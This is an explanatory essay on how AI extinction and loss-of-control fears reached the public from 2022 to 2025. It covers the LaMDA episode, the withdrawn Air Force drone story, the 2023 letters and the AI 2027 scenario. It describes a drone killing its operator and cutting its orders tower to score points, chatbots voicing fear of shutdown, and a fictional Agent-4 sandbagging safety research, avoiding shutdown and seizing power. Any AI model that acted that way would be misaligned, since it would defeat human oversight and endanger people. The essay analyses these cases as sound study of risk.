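In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a person. He had begun talking to it in autumn 2021 to check it for hate speech and discriminatory language, and became intrigued when it wrote about its rights. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). Two senior managers examined and rejected the claim. Google then put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and he went to the press. Tiku (2022) told his story in the Washington Post on 11 June, in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*.

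Lemoine and a colleague assembled the document from nine conversations over two days, though it reads like a single interview. LaMDA's answers describe loneliness, a soul and "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death". Lemoine and his colleague reordered some passages and reworded some of their own questions, but left LaMDA's answers as they were. They explained this at the end of the document.

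The questions are a bigger problem than the editing. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. Some of its answers could not have been true, such as that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. It also claimed that anyone looking at its code would find variables that tracked its emotions. Lemoine replied that it wasn't that easy, because the system was a network of billions of numbers and nobody knew how to find feelings in them.

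Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. But if LaMDA gave people the answers they seemed to want, its agreement with Lemoine was not evidence of personhood either.

Google's spokesman Brian Gabriel similarly replied that such systems imitate the kinds of exchanges found in millions of sentences. He added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and no one else had claimed that it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). In July the company dismissed Lemoine for violating its employment and data security policies. It described his claims as "wholly unfounded" (CNN, 2022).

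Google had commercial reasons to deny that LaMDA was sentient, but critics of the company agreed with it. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had also fired, who said that systems like LaMDA model how people express intentions in text and do not develop intentions themselves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Lemoine's impression to seeing a face in the moon.

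None of this proves that LaMDA had no experiences. Lemoine acknowledged in his document that there is no settled theory of sentience, and without one, no test could settle the question. Opinion inside Google also varied more than the company's statements suggested. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the managers who rejected Lemoine's claim, had just written in The Economist that neural networks were making strides toward consciousness. But a chatbot's reports of feelings are very weak evidence that it has them, because it learned to write from the writing of people who have feelings.

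Sentience is also a different question from loss of control. People may be able to wrong a sentient machine, for example by switching it off. But Bostrom's pi machine would resist control without feeling anything, and a machine that dreaded being switched off might be unable to prevent it. LaMDA produced sentences about fear, but Lemoine didn't report that it tried to stay switched on. He wasn't warning of danger, either. In a last message to about 200 colleagues, he called LaMDA "a sweet kid who just wants to help the world" and asked them to take care of it.

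Tiku's article already included Google's denial, the views of sceptics and her own conversation with LaMDA, so later reporters had little to correct, but the article still became a sensation. Timnit Gebru, another AI ethics researcher who had been forced out of Google, objected that the debate drew attention away from harm AI systems could already do.

### The Air Force drone

The third story began at a conference on military aviation in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what he called a simulated test. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator refused some strikes, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for this, so it destroyed the communications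 tower the operator used to give it orders.

Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, gave the drone story a few paragraphs under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Their very long report was for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the event. People shared extracts on Twitter, and the story went viral days after the May 2023 statement on extinction. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) mentioned the statement at the end.

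On 2 June the society added a note to its report. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. In the note, reprinted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), he also said "We've never run that experiment" and that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". Air Force spokeswoman Ann Stefanek told reporters that the service had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's comments seemed to have been "taken out of context".

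That last explanation is hard to accept, because the society's report quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", and no context makes that hypothetical. His admission that he misspoke fits the record better. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) notes that outsiders can't verify every simulation the Air Force has run, and that nobody has established where the thought experiment came from. But after the only source withdrew the claim, no evidence remained that the test had happened.

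This correction spread much faster than Facebook's. Robinson publicised it on Twitter the same day, and Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported the denial. PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, though the article's web address still contains the original claim. Screenshots were harder to correct, and Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) addressed an Instagram post that still showed an earlier Vice article.

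### Off switches and thin sources

All three stories were about switching a machine off. Facebook's staff supposedly rushed to shut down their chatbots, LaMDA was supposedly afraid of being switched off, and the drone in Hamilton's story killed the operator who could stop it from firing. The public already knew this plot from HAL and Skynet. The stories also gave the machines human motives. They portrayed bots that had slipped into broken English as conspiring in a private code, and Hamilton said that his drone "started realising" that the operator was preventing it from earning points.

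Each alarm rested on little evidence: some garbled lines from a training run, an edited transcript, and a summary of a talk. The journalists were not equally to blame. Reporters who covered Facebook's bots could have checked the story against a free paper. Tiku tested Lemoine's claim before she published it, and Robinson and Bridgewater accurately reported what a senior officer had told their conference. Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group and Hamilton oversaw AI testing for the Air Force, so a reader who trusted only insiders would have been misled in two of the three cases.

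### What the drone story got right

Hamilton's invented test illustrates the real problem that a machine may gain by disabling the people who supervise it. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys and finds ten sites, but the operator forbids three of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it scores 70. If it kills the operator first, it can destroy all ten and score 100. A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator cuts that score to 50, so obeying scores higher again. But the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders, because that carries no penalty.

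Penalising attacks on the tower would leave the drone free to block the order some other way. The designers could instead award points each time the drone obeys a refusal. If they awarded 10 points, the drone would score the same whether it obeyed or disobeyed. If they awarded more, it would gain by provoking the operator into refusing.

This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, so the story illustrates the steps about goals that Hawking and his co-authors left out in 2014. It is irrelevant to the steps they included, because a drone that hunts missile sites is nowhere near superintelligent.

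But for a flawed scoring rule to produce a revolt, the drone would also have to learn that the refusals came from a person, that it could attack that person, and that the orders passed through the tower. In a simulation it could learn this only if programmers had included the operator and the tower as things it could destroy. A thought experiment also can't show how often a trained system would find such a plan, or whether engineers would notice in time, the point on which LeCun and Russell disagreed. Hamilton was right that the outcome was plausible, but wrong to suggest that this made the experiment unnecessary. In 2026 reporters could cover a documented attack by AI agents.

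## The letters of 2023 after ChatGPT

Hardly anyone who read Hawking's and Musk's warnings in 2014 had used a machine that could hold a conversation. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try on a website, on 30 November 2022. Within a year, leading scientists and company heads had signed a warning about human extinction, and 28 countries had signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm.

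The first scare came from Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. In February 2023 it gave a limited group of users a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved Roose, who was "not happily married". The newspaper put the story on its front page. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot* (The New York Times), Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. He admitted that he had pushed the chatbot beyond ordinary use, and he knew that such systems predict the next word. But he now worried that they would learn to influence people, and might one day carry out dangerous acts of their own.

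As with LaMDA, a chatbot's statement that it wants to escape is weak evidence that it does. Microsoft was also plainly in control, and it limited the number of exchanges after blaming very long conversations, which it said could confuse the model. But its engineers had not intended this behaviour, and Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that it would have been "impossible to discover in the lab". Mollman found reason to doubt that. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India had posted similar messages from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum. Fortune could not confirm that the messages were genuine, though Microsoft said it had tested a Sydney in India. The episode gives modest support to the fifth step of the technical argument, that developers find it hard to check what their training has produced.

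### A letter asking for a pause

In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild letter of 2015, published a much bolder one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue.

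The letter presents the risks as four questions. The first two are whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and untruth, and whether they should automate away all jobs. The last two, the only ones about superintelligence, are whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

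The signatories' main reason for a pause was competition between laboratories, which they said were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." They did not explain why a very capable machine would act against people. A footnote lists works that do, including Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's report, but it also lists a paper that Gebru co-wrote on the harms of large language models. Readers who skipped the footnotes got the conclusion of the technical argument without the steps about machines' goals, much as Hawking's readers had in 2014.

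According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Omohundro, and Gary Marcus, who had mocked the idea that LaMDA was sentient. The early list was unreliable because someone had shared the letter before publication and people had added false names.

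Bengio was the most important new signatory. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to invent the methods behind modern AI. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, as did a few researchers at DeepMind. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and their companies were among the few whose work a pause would have stopped.

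The proposal had practical problems too. There was no agreed measure of a system's power, so the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the computing power used in training. It also conceded that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months. It cited as a precedent the biologists who had halted some of their experiments before meeting at Asilomar in 1975, an example Horvitz and Selman had seen no need to follow in 2009. Selman now signed the institute's letter, and within days Horvitz and 18 other current and former leaders of the AAAI signed a separate letter about the risks of AI.

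### Yudkowsky in Time

On the day the pause letter came out, Time published an article by Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", which he called "the obvious thing that would happen".

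Yudkowsky gave more of the technical argument than the letter had. He wrote that people did not know how to make a machine care about them, and that nobody could read its aims from the "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers inside it. A machine that did not care would have other uses for the atoms people are made of, a line he had used since 2008. He argued that it would not need to be conscious, and that it would not stay inside a computer for long. Laboratories already made proteins to order for anyone who emailed them a DNA sequence, which he thought would give it a way out.

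Yudkowsky's certainty depends heavily on the further claim that people will get no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. Carlsmith had been less sure, partly because he expected weaker systems to give some warning first. Yudkowsky answered that a laboratory could cross an important threshold without noticing. That is a reason to doubt that warnings will come in time, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that they won't.

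Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He said governments should shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. When critics accused him of proposing violence, and even nuclear strikes, he added notes to the article explaining that he meant lawful force to back a treaty, and that the nuclear risk was retaliation by the other side. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

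The article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, reached people who had never heard of him. It came up at a White House press briefing, as a reader noted in a comment on the copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many members worry about such risks.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google. Hinton, who was 75, had worked since 1972 on neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. He told the reporter, Cade Metz, that part of him now regretted his life's work. He had not signed the pause letter or the AAAI leaders' letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left.

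Metz wrote that Hinton's immediate worry was that false pictures, videos and text would leave people unable to tell what was true. His next concern was jobs. Further ahead, he feared that systems would pick up unexpected behaviour from their data and that people would let them run code the systems had written. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said.

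Hinton explained some of his reasoning in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. Many copies of one digital system can learn different things and share them instantly, as though 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. This is a reason to expect very capable machines, but it does not show what they would do. Hinton also described something close to instrumental convergence, saying that a robot able to set its own sub-goals might conclude "I need to get more power". But he called this a nightmare scenario and imagined Vladimir Putin giving robots that ability, so a listener could easily take it for a warning about misuse, whereas the danger Bostrom described does not require a malicious user.

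Hinton's advice was also hard to follow. He told Metz that companies should not scale the technology further until they knew whether they could control it. But he told the BBC, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff," because the short-term benefits outweighed the risks and China would take the lead if America stopped. A government could reconcile these statements by allowing new uses of AI but not larger models. Hinton did not say this explicitly, and said he was an expert on the science, not policy.

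Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI, not to criticise the company. He was correcting some coverage that made his departure sound like a protest, and Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* reprints the correction. He thought Google had behaved very responsibly, and he also felt it was time to retire.

Hinton's warning deserves more weight than Hawking's or Musk's because he knew the technology as well as anyone and was admitting that he had misjudged how fast it would advance. His expertise is more useful for judging that speed than for predicting the goals of a machine that nobody has built. Metz noted that many of Hinton's students and colleagues still called the threat hypothetical.

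### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement of a single sentence. The signatories wanted the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* names one risk, extinction, without giving reasons, describing how or when AI might cause it, or specifying who should do what. The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long as the statement, explains only that people found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks and that the organisers wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously. The AI researcher David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people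 would agree with it than with a longer letter.

The statement drew a wide range of signatories. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three companies missing from the pause letter: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Gates and Kurzweil, who had spent decades telling people to look forward to superintelligence. Both chairs of the Asilomar panel also signed, 14 years after the panel reported "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control. This time the organisers checked signatures by email or through personal contact. No leaders from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, signed. LeCun, its chief AI scientist, was therefore the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners not to sign.

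The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had endorsed a weaker claim, that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside preventing nuclear war. People can think a danger much less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to work on both. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb and pointed out that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19. These are reasons to prepare early, but they do not show how a machine might escape human control. Most of the dangers in the centre's summary for journalists, which BBC News had published, involved people misusing AI.

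A signature on this statement is still better evidence of worry than one on the letter of 2015, because the statement explicitly mentions extinction, while the letter did not contain the word "risk". But signatories might have had different dangers in mind, such as an escaped superintelligence or a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help, and one might have put the chance at 50 per cent and another at 1 per cent. The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers would not dismiss the danger, but almost no evidence that they accepted the technical argument.

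### What had changed since 2014

A physicist, a car maker and a retired software executive dominated the headlines in 2014 and early 2015. Sceptics could reply, as Popular Science did, that AI experts were calmer. That reply became much harder to give in 2023, when two of the three scientists most responsible for the technology said they were worried too. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who were also AI researchers, still thought extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely and worried that the subject would draw attention from present dangers.

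DeepMind's founders had signed the 2015 letter, but it only recommended research. In 2023, the company heads Hassabis, Altman and Amodei went further, warning that the kind of product they sold might one day lead to human extinction, while they continued to build it.

ChatGPT itself probably mattered as much as the names on the letters. Readers of Bostrom had to imagine a capable machine, but readers in 2023 could use one. Its fluency made it easier to believe that people could build a superintelligence, and the improvement from one model to the next made fast progress more believable. But using ChatGPT couldn't show people whether a much more powerful successor would resist being switched off.

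### A summit and no pause

No company paused, and no government had imposed a moratorium when the six months ended in September 2023. The companies went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4. Musk, the best-known person to call for a pause, had launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Two of its other founders had signed the statement on extinction.

The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories wanted a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued. Hinton doubted that a worldwide agreement could work, because a country can hide AI research more easily than a nuclear weapons programme. The statement on extinction avoided this problem because a company could sign it without changing what it did.

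Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". On 1 and 2 November 2023 his government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing and Good had worked. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls it the first of its kind.

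The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a joint declaration. The declaration mentions "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, through either deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The United States and China had therefore both accepted a document that included the central worry of the technical argument, though in very cautious language. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that the text did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone on Earth, but still graded the wording "maybe B+".

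The British government was a little more direct, telling Parliament that those attending had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gave the companies a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but it did not oblige them to do anything. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, to discuss working together on safety tests. China had joined the declaration but is not among the countries listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

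The Bletchley summit took up the pause letter's call for outside oversight, but not its proposal that companies be required to show a system was safe before training it. After the summit, companies could still train any system they chose while governments worked out how to test the results.

### What the news was about

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined how news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's launch. The sample was 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after it. They came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian.

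The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract calls it a tenfold rise. The researchers then used a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, a theft or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label connected with danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. These figures imply that the 18 sites went from about 50 such articles a month to about 377. Most of that increase came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole, since the share with danger language rose by only about a fifth.

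To identify the source of the danger, two of the researchers separately read 200 danger-related sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. AI was the source in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. In many of the others, AI was a remedy, such as a program that detects fraud. The table gives the average of the two readers' counts.

| Danger from AI | Before (of 200) | After (of 200) |
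|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or very broad | 29 | 58.5 |
| To humanity's existence | 22 | 34 |
| Crime and cheating | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| To jobs | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Specific reported cases | 3 | 9 |
| All | 66 | 131.5 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift to fraud and other misuse, and to talk of unspecified "AI risks". Their counts best support the second explanation, since unspecified dangers account for 45 per cent of the increase. Crime and cheating grew proportionally faster but account for only 15 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for threats to humanity's existence, a difference that means little in samples this small. It is clearer that superintelligence did not drive the change. Existential threats fell from a third to about a quarter of the sentences in which AI was the danger. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100 after the launch but remained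 about 1.9 per cent of the total.

The share of language about warnings tripled, and the study also found more statements and more mentions of people in leading positions, as one would expect if much of the coverage reported that somebody important had warned about AI. Such reports can leave out what the danger is, particularly when the warning gives no reasons. The study period ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the statement on extinction, so it includes the pause letter and Hinton's resignation but almost none of what came next. The study also excluded paywalled newspapers such as the New York Times, which had published the stories about Bing and Hinton.

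*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later study, covers more of the period. It used an AI model to pick out 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some harm or risk from AI. About half dealt with risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third with legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24 per cent, or about 1,200 articles, mentioned existential risks, a category that includes loss of control and misaligned AI. In a check of 1,060 summaries, the model put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate could noticeably change the 7 per cent figure, but not enough to close the gap with risks to society.

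Counts like these also depend on how researchers define their categories. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a category for AI safety that combined loss of control with ordinary failures. This category appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles about AI's harms. Within it, left-leaning American outlets reported that people could easily get round ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and losing control of civilisation.

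## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence in 2025

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for an open-ended ban on superintelligence. Two works published earlier that year had argued at length, to large new audiences, that humans could lose control of AI: *AI 2027*, a story written as a month-by-month history of the near future, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

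### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the story's main author, had worked on governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, and wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others. One of them, the popular blogger Scott Alexander, turned the team's material into a readable story. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people before publishing the scenario on 3 April 2025.

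*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its researchers find better methods 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. In March 2027 a model called Agent-3 can do the work of the best human programmer. OpenBrain runs enough copies to match 50,000 such programmers working at 30 times human speed, but research goes only four times as fast because experiments still need computing power and people still choose most of them. The models then get better at choosing experiments, and by September a successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Its copies make a year's worth of progress in methods every week, and superintelligence follows in December.

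OpenBrain loses control because of how it trains these models. It writes rules for them, including one about honesty, but can check honesty only on tasks with clear answers. Most of the training rewards success at hard tasks. Agent-4 therefore develops its own aims, roughly to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. When OpenBrain has Agent-4 design the next model, Agent-4 plans to make that model loyal to itself.

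In the scenario "AI 2027", the company finds evidence that Agent-4 has been secretly sabotaging some safety research. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on that research, suggesting that it had been deliberately doing worse. Someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

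AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is so useful that officials, generals and businesses trust it with more and more. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control, though almost nobody notices. The American and Chinese systems later make a deal disguised as a peace treaty. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same start.

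Hawking's article of 2014 and the pause letter did not explain why a machine would act against people. *AI 2027* gives a reason, and in its story the machine takes power mostly by being helpful, which is less like Skynet than most public versions. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story needs ten developments, each with a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 35 per cent chance. Lifland defended this level of detail in August 2026 on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He agreed that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought it valuable to work through specific possibilities, even unlikely ones.

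Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, by the team's own count. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo and introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat said the report gave him about two hours of dark thoughts before his attention turned to tariffs, the new pope and his children. Vice President JD Vance also read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Vance considered a pause conceivable but worried that it would help China, which is also why the committee in the story carries on. His reading of the scenario suggests unusual reach for a work of this kind, but not a change in American policy.

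### The forecasting model

The AI 2027 scenario came with research supplements and a computer model for forecasting when AI would match the best programmers. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which criticized that model but not the rest of the scenario.

The model used METR's measure of the length of programming task that AI can complete, here with 80 per cent success. It started at 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. In one version, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40 per cent, each doubling then took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings, however large, therefore cannot exceed

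4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, regardless of the starting point or the length of task that counts as superhuman. Titotal pointed out that even if AI started with tasks of a nanosecond, the curve would predict a superhuman programmer before the end of 2029. Using 5 per cent instead of 10 per cent would double the limit to 90 months, yet the original model included no uncertainty about the 10 per cent.

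The forecasters expected doublings to speed up mainly because they thought long tasks have a lot in common, so someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one. Titotal doubted that this held for AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones. A defender could also say that the curve was only an approximation for the next few years and that nobody meant it to run to infinity, which is a fair reason to use a curve of this kind but does not justify choosing this particular one.

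Lifland checked titotal's critique for errors before publication, accepted some of its points and changed the model. By July the team's updates had pushed the median date back by a year and a half. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

### How the dates have fared

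The year in the title was the one the team thought most likely, but many readers took it as a firm prediction. A forecaster can think one year is the most likely and still expect the event to come later, because the later years combined can be more likely. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman programmer was 2030. In November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* to explain this.

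The forecasts moved later for a while. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Within about three months, they had moved their dates earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than either expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

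Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their team's own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat their forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph they first published, but that graph contained an error, and progress was slightly ahead of the corrected version.

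*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported larger errors. In the story, China merges its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The biggest error was that the team had expected AI to become a much more prominent issue for the public, but the survey it used to track this showed no rise.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 sharply changed the team's view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7, which would put it five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their latest model had given such a speed-up by that month a chance of under 4 per cent. They all now thought that AI better suited to research than any human team would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

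The scenario's dates therefore look much better at the end of 2026 than they did a year earlier, but this does little to show that the original model was sound. Titotal had objected to its reasoning, and a badly supported forecast can still come true. The new forecast also relies heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that several prominent people had shortened their forecasts after METR's report, but many sceptics remained.

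Even if the dates prove accurate, they are mainly evidence about the second step of the technical argument, the speed of progress. They are much weaker evidence about whether the resulting system would turn on its makers, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors admitted they were very uncertain about that. They had also presented the story as a forecast, not advice. By July 2026 they were recommending a verified slowdown, agreed between the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

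### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares were much more certain. According to *Book Review*, a favourable account of their September 2025 book, they claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques. The book's title omits these two conditions, which leave open the possibility that people might one day build one safely. The reviewer agreed with the claim but wanted to add the word "probably".

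Their case begins with the idea that companies grow AI rather than design it. A bridge engineer can say what each beam is for, but AI developers can't do the same for the numbers in a trained system. According to India's World's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers adjust the numbers by a procedure called gradient descent until the outputs become useful, but nobody understands what happens inside.

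Yudkowsky and Soares then use human evolution to argue that a system grown in this way is unlikely to have the aims its developers wanted. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to have as many as possible. It gave people a taste for sweet things, for example, because sweet foods tended to be rich in energy, and people later used their intelligence to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Similarly, training might give an AI a liking for something that happened to go with high scores. Once it was powerful enough to get that thing in other ways, it would no longer need to do what its developers had rewarded.

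The analogy with evolution gives good reason to doubt that a system trained to be helpful must want to help. It also shows why good behaviour in training might not last, just as sweetness stopped being a reliable guide to food once people could manufacture it. But developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, inspect what they are building and throw out a design that will cause trouble later, though they cannot yet do these things well. Selection also left people with some of the motives it favoured, such as love for their children. The analogy therefore supports the claim that training could easily go wrong better than the claim that it must. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that everyone would die also depends on the machine being unstoppable and having no reason to spare people.

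Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, cites nuclear agreements as models. It rejects the milder option of preparing now for a possible halt later, on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Aaron Scher, who works at the same institute, also described a treaty to halt development in an August 2025 talk. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research.

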